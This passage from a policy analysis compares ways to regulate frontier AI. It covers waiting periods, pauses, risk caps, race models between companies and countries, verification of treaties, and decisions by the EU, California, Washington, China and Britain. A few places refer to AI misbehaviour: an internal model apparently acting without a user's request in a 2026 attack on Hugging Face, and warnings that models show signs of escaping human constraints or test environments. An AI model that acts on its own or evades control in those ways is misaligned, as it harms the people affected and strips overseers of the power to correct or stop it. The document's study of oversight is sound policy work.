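Approval ranks as a lighter burden than a waiting period because a 45-day test delays each product by 45 days, while the delays from a waiting period add up with each generation of models. If testing produced many false alarms, approval would be the heavier burden. A risk cap ranks in the middle because it could barely affect a company or halt it completely, depending on the assessors.

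The Sanders–Casar bill ranks first on oversight because the new department could monitor development from the planning stage and order a system destroyed. A risk cap would be almost as powerful if the assessors were competent and independent, but it could fall to the bottom half of the ranking if Westover is right about them. Compute shares would put auditors inside the companies and give more time, but they would not let anyone stop a particular dangerous model. Neither would a pause, since existing models would keep running.

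An agency could ease a waiting period or a compute share by changing a number, if Congress allows it. Approval and risk caps are harder to undo because they create officials and licensed testers whose jobs depend on them. A pause is legally simple to end, but companies would restart with more chips and better methods, so AI might improve very suddenly. The ban is meant to be permanent, and repealing it would not bring back a dissolved company.

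A legislator who is unsure how dangerous AI research will become could therefore start with a short waiting period or a 5% safety share and tighten it as evidence comes in. To enforce either rule, inspectors must know how a company uses its computing power. Congress could require audited accounts of that use now, at a small cost to a handful of developers, and inspectors would need the same accounts to enforce a pause or a ban.

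## Rival companies and countries

A strict rule can fail even if every company it covers obeys, because it may not cover every developer. Suppose a law slows a careful developer, and a less careful one that the law doesn't cover takes the lead. Public authorities would then know less about the most advanced AI than before, and people might be less able to correct or stop it. Senator Cruz relied on the international version of this argument when he described AI as a race with China. The same problem can arise between companies within one country, where a national law can do more to prevent it.

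### Two companies in a race

Imagine two companies competing for a prize of $100 billion. Each can work carefully or rush. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning, but a company that rushes against a careful rival wins 80% of the time. The chance of a disaster that destroys the prize is 10% if both are careful, 20% if one rushes and 40% if both do. The expected payoffs, in billions of dollars, are:

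| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | A gets 45, B gets 45 | A gets 16, B gets 64 |
| A rushes | A gets 64, B gets 16 | A gets 30, B gets 30 |

Whatever B does, A earns more by rushing. B faces the same choice, so both rush, and each expects to earn $30 billion instead of the $45 billion it would expect if neither rushed. A rule against rushing that binds both is worth $15 billion to each, not counting the harm a disaster would do to anyone else. A rule that binds only A still cuts the chance of disaster from 40% to 20%, but B is then likely to win.

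The temptation to rush depends on how much rushing improves a company's chance of beating a careful rival. If that chance rose to only 55%, the company would expect $44 billion from rushing, slightly less than from staying careful. If it rose to 80%, the company would rush unless doing so raised the chance of disaster above about 44%. If rushing added no danger, the rule would burden the companies without benefiting them.

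### What recent models add

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Companies divide limited resources between speed and safety. With more companies in the race, each spends a larger share on speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. Beyond a certain number, companies keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. In an article by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), Dziuda explains that a disaster would also hurt a company that had dropped out, so it may as well stay in and hope to win.

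In the same model, a common rule relieves the pressure to cut safety, which gives companies a reason to ask for regulation other than shutting out competitors. The model also suggests that restricting computing power can backfire, because when there are only a few companies, extra resources may make AI safer by giving each company enough for both speed and safety.

Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors think that if one company could convincingly commit to caution, its rivals should slow down too. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds that they would slow only part of the way. In the 18-month scenario Gan also used to study pacing, three companies race at full speed and face a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common limit on research extends the 18 months to 69 and cuts the chance to about 4%. Requiring every company to spend 25% of its computing power on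 safety, with no limit on speed, cuts it only to 54%. The September accord at the White House sets no common limit on research, so in this model it does not slow the race.

Gan set the strength of competition so that the companies would choose the 18-month pace. The common limit is also the one that suits the companies best, and it doesn't account for what customers would lose by waiting more than four extra years.

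In the payoff table, each company chooses once. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two companies watch each other and change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, where 1 is the fastest a company can develop AI. Disaster becomes possible only when AI gets ahead of safety research, and it ends both companies' profits. A company's profits grow at rate α with its own progress and shrink at rate β with its rival's. If the yearly hazard λ is constant once AI is ahead, the outcome depends on two cutoffs:

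only racing lasts if λ < (1 − g)(α − β)

only pacing lasts if λ > (1 − g)α

For example, if safety research moves at half speed, α is 30% a year and β is 25%, the cutoffs are 2.5% and 15% a year. Between these cutoffs, either racing or pacing can last. Both companies prefer to slow down together, but neither gains by slowing down if it expects the other to race. In this range, a law mainly has to assure each company that the other will comply. Below 2.5%, the companies prefer to race, although the public may not, since it stands to lose more than profits.

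Secret models make pacing harder, because a company can build a large lead if its rival takes a long time to discover what it has developed internally. In the middle range, pacing lasts only if rivals discover each other's internal models soon enough, which is another reason to require disclosure of these models.

In January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would probably support a pause if every competitor joined. Amodei agreed but added that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement". *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes both and models how trust affects such a decision, assuming that stopping is permanent. If each company thinks its rival is too likely to be one that never stops, both race until disaster. Faster detection usually helps, but at moderate levels of trust it can give each company a reason to wait for the other to stop first.

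A national law can solve much of this problem because it binds every company in the country and can punish those that cheat. Companies would struggle to do the same by themselves. Amodei notes that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support.

### How much delay a country can afford

American law does not bind developers in China. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped. Chinese companies use American algorithms and train their models on the output of American models, a method called distillation. If American companies stopped, Chinese companies would soon run out of new work to copy.

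Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, shows how much copying those figures imply. If a follower's own research runs at a steady speed and copying closes a fixed share of the gap each month, then:

catch-up time / lead = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u

Here u is the follower's progress from copying divided by its progress from its own research when the leader stops. A six-month lead takes 12 months to close if u is about 3.9, which means copying supplies about 80% of the follower's progress. Gan's model implies this share, but nobody has measured it directly. China would catch up in about eight months if copying supplied half of its progress, and in six months if it supplied none.

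Other evidence also suggests the lead may be short. The Chinese commentator 周 (2026) argues in *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* that the gap keeps narrowing, noting that Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July, came fourth in a ranking of 189 models, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. He gives no figure in months, and such rankings leave out the stronger models that American companies keep for internal use. Theft could matter more than rankings. The AI Futures Project thinks American companies are far from secure against foreign governments, so China might get superhuman AI soon after an American company builds it.

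By these estimates, the United States could adopt some domestic rules without losing its lead over China. A 45-day test before release need not delay a company's internal research. A 60–90-day waiting period is riskier. Lifland estimates that it would delay very capable AI by 3.5 to 5 months, which could use up a four-month lead if China kept its pace. Amodei hopes pacing will gain a year or two, but the second year would probably require China's cooperation.

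Slowing the leader would also slow followers that depend on copying. In Gan's scenario, the leader could cut capability research from 50% of its computing power to less than 1% and still stay ahead. But the follower's own AI could still cause a catastrophe, so Gan counts the danger from both countries:

| Policy | Worldwide chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Both countries race | 80% |
| Leader puts 5% of computing power into capability research and 25% into safety | 41% |
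| Leader pauses for a year and does safety research | 29% |
| Both pause for a year and do safety research | 27% |
| Both pause for two years and do safety research | 7% |
| Leader makes its researchers use older models | 87% |
| Leader caps its own monthly risk | 97% |

A one-year pause by the leader alone achieves nearly as much here as a joint pause. The last two rules backfire because they slow the leader at a late stage, when AI is most dangerous, and let the follower catch up. This counts against the risk cap that the AI Futures Project considered ideal in August.

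These figures all assume that the first country to reach the end of the scenario also ends the danger from the other one, for example by defending against its AI. Without that assumption, a two-year joint pause leaves a 79% chance of catastrophe instead of 7%. The table is therefore weak evidence for any particular policy, but it shows that a rule can make the world more dangerous even while making one country's AI safer.

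Even if a rival overtakes a leader that has paused, its lead might not last. In the scenario, the follower has nobody left to copy once it passes the leader, and the leader regains first place after restarting. Being overtaken matters if the follower can use a brief lead to gain a lasting advantage. RAND warns that governments could overreact to a temporary lead or miss the conditions that make one last.

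### Chip export controls

A government can hold its own companies back for longer if it also slows their foreign rivals. Chinese companies had been getting around American export controls by using advanced Nvidia chips in data centers outside China. Since November 19, 2026, a US rule has required licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that the Chinese AI company Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost all access to such chips abroad.

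In Gan's scenario, halving the growth of the follower's research capacity extends the catch-up time from 12 months to only 13.3. Halving the rate of copying extends it to 14.9, so protecting models and algorithms from theft and distillation may be worth at least as much as controlling chips. If the chip rule slowed all Chinese research by as much as Moonshot fears for its own releases, the effect would be larger, since halving the follower's own research speed in the formula above gives a catch-up time of about 16 months.

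### Verifying an agreement

Two countries can face the same payoffs as the two companies, but no government stands above them to enforce a rule, so they would have to check on each other. The AI Futures Project's "Plan A" describes a scenario in which the United States and China pause frontier development from 2035 to 2040. Each country would declare its computing hardware, and inspectors would count chips and audit data centers. Companies could train models only in audited facilities. Inspectors would also have to look for undeclared data centers.

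Nuclear inspection is the usual precedent for verifying limits on AI. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, concludes that, with preparation, verifying these limits could be no harder than the problems nuclear inspectors have already managed. Governments would need secure, affordable ways to check what chips are doing without exposing private data. Baker also recommends starting with an incomplete inspection system that governments can quickly complete once they agree to. Preparation takes time, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns against waiting for a catastrophe before starting. Verification could become much harder if developers learn to train powerful models with less computing power or across many scattered sites.

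Inspectors don't have to catch every violation to deter cheating. In Gan's example, a country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both sides pause, 3.2 if it advances secretly and succeeds, and 1.0 if both race. If the other side detects the cheating in time, it resumes development and both are back in the race. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance q of timely detection satisfies:

q × 1.0 + (1 − q) × 3.2 = 2.5, so q ≈ 32%

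A country that cheated anyway would still succeed about two times in three.

Detecting cheating in time becomes harder during a pause, because both countries keep adding chips. A follower that secretly resumed development could catch up in 12 months at the start of the pause, in 8.6 months after a year and in 5.7 months after two. After two years, inspectors would need to find cheating about twice as fast to deter it. Gan assumes that faster inspection costs more, and after about 19 months the inspection needed costs more than either country gains from the agreement. Halving the cost extends that limit to about 32 months, still well short of Plan A's five years, and doubling it prevents an agreement from starting.

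The 19-month figure depends on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration. With the catastrophe risks from the table above, the agreement could hold only between about months 6 and 10. The direction of the effect is more credible than the date. The effect suggests limiting new computing power as well as research, and it also matters for the terms of withdrawal. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) calls the 1991 START treaty on nuclear weapons perhaps the closest precedent, and START required six months' notice of withdrawal. A country that discovered cheating two years into an AI pause could be overtaken before the six months ended.

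If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it could catch up in 4.4 months, which is too little time for an agreement to start at Gan's original inspection cost. Export controls that keep China short of chips could therefore make a pause easier to enforce, but they may also make China less willing to join.

### What China said in November

On November 16, 2026, Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (青原, 2026), an essay warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. 青原 wrote that during an "intelligence explosion", a period of very rapid improvement, AI might develop goals that people did not intend and even threaten human survival. 青原 argued that no country could handle such risks alone, and blamed repeated unilateral export controls for reducing trust between the major powers and blocking cooperation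 on military AI and joint risk assessment.

Its proposals were more cautious than its warnings. On November 27, 求是网's *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026) proposed that AI must always remain under human control, but that each country should choose its own rules and nobody should impose a single model of regulation. It also proposed that countries begin by cooperating on less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. This might build trust, but would not require either country to slow frontier research or admit inspectors to its data centers.

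China's foreign ministry has also spoken in general terms. When a reporter asked in September about American calls to slow AI, its spokesperson supported safeguards to keep AI from "getting out of control" but did not endorse a slowdown, according to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026). In mid-November the ministry called for cooperation on AI governance and said it was in contact with Washington about a possible summit, according to EconoTimes' *China Rejects Political Divisions in AI, Says U.S. Summit Talks Continue* (2026).

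These statements suggest that China is willing to talk, but they are weak evidence that it would accept binding limits. Because China trails the United States in AI, it would benefit from an American slowdown and looser export controls, so it loses little by praising cooperation. An offer to declare its computing hardware or let foreign inspectors into a data center would be much better evidence, because it would expose something China has reason to keep secret.

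## How governments have decided so far

A government's decisions are better evidence than its statements of how it weighs burden against oversight. The European Union passed strict rules and then postponed many of them. California rejected a strict bill and signed a lighter one, while the US federal government has so far relied on voluntary cooperation. The reasons officials gave don't always explain these decisions.

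### The European Union

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it also considered a voluntary label for trustworthy AI, separate laws for each industry, and mandatory rules for all AI. It chose to regulate each system according to the risk of its use. The European Commission's *AI Act*, a guide to the law, describes four tiers:

- **Unacceptable risk:** The law bans nine practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools.
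- **High risk:** Systems that sort job applications, score exams or assist in surgery, for example, must meet detailed requirements.
- **Limited risk:** Companies must be open about the use of AI, for instance by telling people that they are talking to a chatbot.
- **Minimal risk:** Most AI, such as spam filters, has no new duties.

The Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, added a separate chapter on general-purpose models during the negotiations. That chapter covers frontier AI, while the tiers mostly cover what organizations use AI for.

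The EU's AI Act took effect in August 2024, but most of its requirements were due to start later. The next month, Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and head of the European Central Bank, published *The future of European competitiveness*, a report the European Commission had requested. Draghi warned that Europe was falling behind the United States in technology, partly because of its rules. He counted about 100 EU laws focused on technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks. In September 2025, he called for a pause on the AI Act's high-risk rules until officials better understood their drawbacks.

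The EU also had a practical problem. Companies were supposed to use technical standards to show that they complied, but the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026) adds that member states were also late in naming the national authorities that would enforce the law. If the EU had kept the original date of August 2, 2026, companies would have had to meet requirements that nobody had fully explained.

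In November 2025 the Commission proposed starting the high-risk rules once the standards and other guidance were ready, and no later than December 2027 for most systems. Industry wanted more than a delay. The trade association DIGITALEUROPE (2026) called a delay urgent but said that rushing through a lightly amended law would "freeze unresolved problems for years". Digital rights groups wanted lawmakers to reject the changes. The Parliament and the Council chose a fixed delay, so companies know when to be ready even if the standards are late again.

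| Rules | Original start | Start after the 2026 changes |
|---|---|---|
| First eight banned practices | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties of general-purpose model makers | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Fines for those makers | August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Marking of AI-generated content by systems already on the market | August 2026 | December 2, 2026 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or of children | None | December 2, 2026 |
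| Stand-alone high-risk systems | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk systems built into regulated products | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

The Council of the EU gave final approval to the changes to the AI Act on June 29, 2026, and they entered into force on July 27, six days before the high-risk rules would have started (White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). The Council's announcement of the vote, *Artificial Intelligence*, gives legal certainty and competitiveness as the reasons for the changes and traces the EU's simplification drive partly to Draghi's report.

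The delay postpones the burden more than it reduces it. The Commission's early estimate put compliance costs at €29,277 a year for each high-risk system, so a company that had not yet begun to comply would save about €39,000 per system over the extra 16 months. White & Case tells its clients that the change does not materially reduce the work. Smaller companies do get simpler paperwork and lower penalties, and the act no longer applies directly to most AI in machinery. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, objects in *AI Omnibus deal* that machinery law deals with physical safety and may miss AI that sets workers' pace or monitors them.

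Raposo (2026), a legal scholar who thinks the act overregulates high-risk systems, criticizes the changes from the other side. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, she calls them more cosmetic than real and says they only gave the EU more time. By October 2026, the standards bodies had published only one of the standards, on quality management. If the rest are late again, the EU will face the same choice in 2027.

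People who apply for jobs or loans will wait 16 months longer for the high-risk tier's protections. But the EU did not relax its oversight of frontier developers. The duties on general-purpose models stayed in force, the power to fine their makers began on schedule, and the Commission's AI Office gained authority over some products those companies build on their own models. The postponement is therefore not evidence that Europe decided frontier rules were too burdensome.

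### California's lighter rule

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. Before training a model that cost more than $100 million and used more than 10^26 operations, a developer would have needed a safety plan and the ability to shut the model down completely. The bill would have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as a cyberattack causing $500 million in damage. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked the developer's compliance every year. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic wrote that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

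Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In his veto message, he argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill would apply strict standards even to a large system's basic functions, regardless of whether anyone was using it in a risky setting. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He noted that the state was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, so it had a lot of jobs and tax revenue to lose.

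Newsom asked a group of academics to study the problem. Their June 2025 report recommended transparency, incident reporting, outside checks and protection for whistleblowers. Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, put much of this into SB 53, a disclosure law. Newsom signed it a year after the veto and said it struck a balance between protecting the public and letting the industry thrive.

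Newsom's veto message only partly explains why he rejected SB 1047 but later signed SB 53. He criticized SB 1047 for leaving out smaller models, but SB 53's compute and revenue thresholds leave out the same models. He accepted that narrow coverage in a bill that put a lighter burden on developers. The main difference is that under SB 53, the state cannot punish a developer for releasing an unreasonably dangerous model if the developer follows its own published framework.

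The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows what California gave up by choosing SB 53 over the stricter SB 1047. SB 53 probably did not require OpenAI to report the attack. SB 1047 would have given a developer 72 hours to report an incident in which a model acted without a user's request and demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. The attack had a good chance of meeting that definition, if the model was expensive enough to be covered. But the law's $100 million threshold might already have needed revision by then, and a strict law could have prompted a stronger effort in Congress to override it.

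### Attempts to override state laws

Preemption means that a national law overrides state laws on the same subject. Its supporters argue that 50 different sets of AI rules would be expensive to follow and would help China. In 2025, the Senate rejected a proposed ban on enforcing state AI laws. The proposal included no federal rules to replace those laws, and many state attorneys general and several Republican governors objected to it. An attempt to add preemption to the annual defense bill failed later that year.

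President Trump then acted alone, signing an order in December 2025 that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states' federal broadband money. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so companies still have to obey state AI laws unless a court or Congress says otherwise. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that same month, and Illinois passed its law in 2026. Lathrop GPM's *New executive order signals evolving federal approach to AI*, a law firm's advice to clients, treats Trump's June 2026 order on frontier models as building on the December one.

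The federal government could have reduced the burden of differing state laws by passing one good national law. Trying to remove the state laws first broadened the opposition, because senators who wanted strict rules could vote with senators who wanted to protect states' powers.

### The June 2026 executive order

President Trump repealed President Biden's main AI safety order within hours of returning to office in January 2025. His administration began to reconsider after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called an urgent meeting to warn Wall Street chief executives about the model's ability to find software flaws.

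U.S. officials drafted an order under which developers would voluntarily show the government their most advanced models. The May draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model, while some industry officials wanted 14 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. Trump canceled the signing on May 21. He told reporters that he wanted to avoid anything that might make America lose its lead over China and everyone else (O'Brien, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*, 2026).

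Twelve days later he signed a version with a limit of 30 days. As the text in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) sets out, the process has several steps:

1. Security agencies develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
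3. A developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that organizations such as banks or utilities can fix their weaknesses early.

The order also says that nothing in this process authorizes a mandatory license or approval for new models. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) emphasizes that companies don't have to share anything. The change from 90 days to 30 therefore matters less than it would in a binding rule, because a company that disliked the longer period could have refused it.

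Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the order, which is unsurprising because they can withdraw at any time. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute called it imperfect but a step in the right direction. He worried that the NSA's director had so much discretion that the government could use the process against companies such as Anthropic, which was then in a contract dispute with the Pentagon. Senator Warner also welcomed the order but said the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled".

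An official later told CBS News that the voluntary framework was complete (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The framework gives public authorities a better view of one danger, cyberattacks, in models that companies plan to share. Authorities would not necessarily have learned through it about an internal model like the one behind most of the attack on Hugging Face. The framework also gives nobody the power to correct or stop an AI system.

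### The debate in autumn 2026

By September the leaders of several top AI companies were themselves calling for a slower pace. Trump dismissed the warnings as coming from "negative forces" raising "things that won't happen", and said that "whoever wins AI wins" (Basu 2026, *Washington's AI paralysis*). His position is consistent with the May cancellation, because delay can only do harm if the dangers are imaginary and the winner takes everything.

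David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's former AI adviser, told companies that want to slow down to do it themselves, without using Washington to force their competitors to follow. Many investors on his side suspect the leading companies of exaggerating the danger to get rules that favor them. These investors also have a financial interest, because venture capitalists profit from the challengers that such rules might hold back. Sacks has a fair point that companies can prove they are serious by acting first, and OpenAI and Anthropic have each made small, temporary changes. But a company that slows down alone may lose to a less careful rival, which would leave the public no safer.

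House Speaker Mike Johnson agreed with Sacks and rejected an emergency moratorium. He said he would call the House back for a vote "if we had the solution", but that Congress should not rush into rules for something it did not yet understand. He wanted Trump, congressional leaders and the heads of the companies to meet first. Congress's lack of understanding is a reasonable objection to detailed technical standards, which can be wrong, but a weaker one to reporting and testing, which would help Congress understand the technology.

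John Thune of South Dakota, the Republican leader in the Senate, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, proposed requiring companies to test for catastrophic risks and report them. This would be a light burden on companies compared with requiring approval before release. Thune's support gave the plan a better start than most AI bills, but Congress did not pass it before the November elections.

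Most Democrats wanted to do more but had not settled on a plan. Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona asked for a special committee with the power to demand documents and testimony, and Chris Van Hollen of Maryland pressed OpenAI to open its models to federal safety reviews. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who usually votes with the Democrats, proposed banning superintelligence. Some Republicans also moved toward stricter rules. Mike Rogers, a Trump ally running for the Senate in Michigan, said Amodei's warning had convinced him that "we must slow down development" so the government could catch up.

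In late September, the only AI measure Congress seemed likely to pass before the elections was a weak one about AI's effect on electricity bills, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026). The White House got AI companies to sign a voluntary accord. Under its terms, as Basu summed them up, the companies would press ahead, project optimism and police themselves. The same day, Trump signed an order that replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

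### The new Congress and the veto

Democrats won the House and the Senate in November and take control in January 2027, as Parekh (2026) described in *AI*, a newsletter on the technology business. Senate Democrats are preparing a comprehensive AI bill. Any bill that the old Congress has not passed by January expires, including Warner's and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill. Sponsors can reintroduce the same text, but they have to start the process over.

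A majority in Congress is not enough to pass a law if the president objects. The Senate's current rules require 60 votes to end debate on most bills, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. A bill with 60 votes in the Senate would need only seven more there to override a veto, but it would still need dozens of Republicans in the House. Basu said in September that agreement on federal AI rules was almost unimaginable until early 2029, whichever party won Congress.

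Londoño draws a different conclusion from the threat of a veto. In November he argued that it gives Congress a reason to write the kind of light federal law he favors, because an administration that wants light rules might sign it. He writes for an institute that opposes most regulation, so the argument suits his side, but it is still a fair reading of the votes. Trump seems much more likely to sign the Thune–Klobuchar plan than Senator Schiff's proposal to license every advanced model.

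Congress could also get a stricter bill past Trump by offering him the preemption of state AI laws he has wanted since 2025 in exchange for binding tests. Whether that would improve oversight depends on the wording, because a federal law that set a maximum standard could replace useful state rules with weaker ones. The federal minimum that Amodei favors would give Trump much less of what he wants.

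The other way is to attach AI rules to a bill that the president can't easily reject, such as the annual defense bill. A president may still veto such a bill, as Trump did in December 2020, partly because it did not repeal a legal protection for internet companies. Congress overrode him by 322 votes to 87 in the House and 81 to 13 in the Senate. Those margins came from broad support for military spending, though, and a disputed AI rule could lose the bill some votes.

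The companies also disagree with each other. On November 30 Amodei asked for a law that would let an agency stop a training run. Within hours, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI published an essay calling for shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Parekh observes that their essay names no role for government and no means of enforcement. OpenAI had supported mandatory testing in June, so the two positions may differ only in emphasis. But a senator who wants to slow AI down can't treat the industry's statements as support for any particular bill.

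### China and Britain

China began to regulate chatbots within months of ChatGPT's release. Its draft rules of April 2023 would have required companies to guarantee that their training data was accurate. After objections from industry and Chinese scholars, the final Interim Measures for generative AI, which took effect that August, required companies only to take effective steps to improve the data. They also exempted research and systems not offered to the Chinese public.

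In China, a company must complete a security assessment and register with the government before it launches a chatbot that could influence public opinion. Under a 2024 standard, the company writes at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, and at least 90% of a sample of the answers must be acceptable. It also prepares questions the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them. Much of the testing concerns political content. Regulators had registered 302 services by the end of 2024, so the requirement has not stopped Chinese companies from releasing AI, although it may have made them slower or more cautious.

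China, unlike the United States, has something close to approval before release. But its rules were designed mainly to control what chatbots say, and a test for forbidden answers shows little about whether an AI agent would escape its test environment. The rules also exempt internal systems, which leaves the same gap as an American rule that applies only to releases. Strict regulation, even by a powerful state, doesn't guarantee oversight of the frontier AI dangers that worry people most.

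Britain chose to wait before passing an AI law. In 2023 its Conservative government asked existing regulators to apply five general principles, such as safety and fairness, to AI without new legislation. The Labour government elected in 2024 promised binding requirements for developers of the most powerful models. In February 2025 The Guardian reported that ministers had delayed the bill, partly to stay in line with the Trump administration and partly because they feared it would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. Ministers later spoke of a broader bill that would also cover copyright, which meant a further delay.

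Britain delayed legislation and put its effort into its AI Security Institute. The institute's work shows that a government can learn a lot without a law, but it depends on companies' cooperation, and the institute could not force a developer to keep providing access. This approach kept the burden on companies low and gave Britain technical skill, but it left the government unable to act on a bad test result.

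### What the public wants

In an August 2024 Pew Research Center survey, 58% of Americans were more concerned that the US government would not go far enough in regulating AI, while 21% were more concerned that it would go too far. The rest were unsure. When Pew asked AI experts the same question, 56% were also more concerned that the government would not go far enough.

In spring 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit that focuses on competition with China, asked people to choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, and developing AI as quickly as possible even if that means fewer rules. Respondents preferred the rules by 80% to 9%. The wording probably increased support for the rules, because data security is popular in its own right and respondents weren't told how much slower development would be. People might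 answer differently if the question mentioned China overtaking the United States.

Both surveys predate the incidents of 2026, so they can't measure how much the attack on Hugging Face changed people's minds. They also don't measure how much the issue matters to voters, who can favor more AI rules and still vote on the price of food. The November 2026 elections provide some evidence of how much voters care. Candidates for governor who promised tougher rules for data centers won in Texas, Ohio and Georgia, according to Parekh. But data centers affect local electricity bills, water and land, so these results are better evidence of anger about those burdens than of support for testing frontier models.

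### What moved each decision

Politicians usually give several reasons for a decision, and their real motives are hard to observe. The judgments below rely on the timing of each decision and on last-minute changes to it, which can help to identify the main motive.

| Decision | Main factor | What else mattered |
|---|---|---|
| California vetoes SB 1047, 2024 | Cost | Opposition from large developers |
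| California signs SB 53, 2025 | Cost, since the new bill was much lighter | Advice from the academics' report |
| Senate rejects a ban on state AI laws, 2025 | Politics in the states | No federal rules to replace them |
| Britain delays its AI bill, 2025 | Rivalry for investment | Relations with the United States |
| Trump cancels the draft order, May 2026 | Rivalry with China | Industry's wish for a shorter review |
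| Trump signs the June order | A warning from Claude Mythos | Rivalry, which kept the order voluntary |
| EU postpones its high-risk rules, 2026 | Cost | Missing technical standards |
| Cruz blocks Warner's bill, September 2026 | Rivalry with China | Disagreement over the new board's powers |

None of these factors explains China's 2023 rules well. The government wanted to control political speech and then softened the rules to reduce their cost to companies.

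Cost and rivalry explain most decisions to delay or weaken a rule. Elections have had little visible effect so far, though that could change when the new Congress meets. The June order is the clearest case of a government doing more because of a danger. It was issued in response to what Claude Mythos could do, before anyone had suffered a disaster. This should encourage anyone who fears that governments will act only after a catastrophe, although the response was voluntary.

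The incidents of summer 2026 changed the debate more than they changed the law. Congress passed its first steamboat safety law three months after the Moselle exploded and killed 151 people. The attack on Hugging Face killed nobody, and almost five months later Congress had passed no binding rule for frontier AI.
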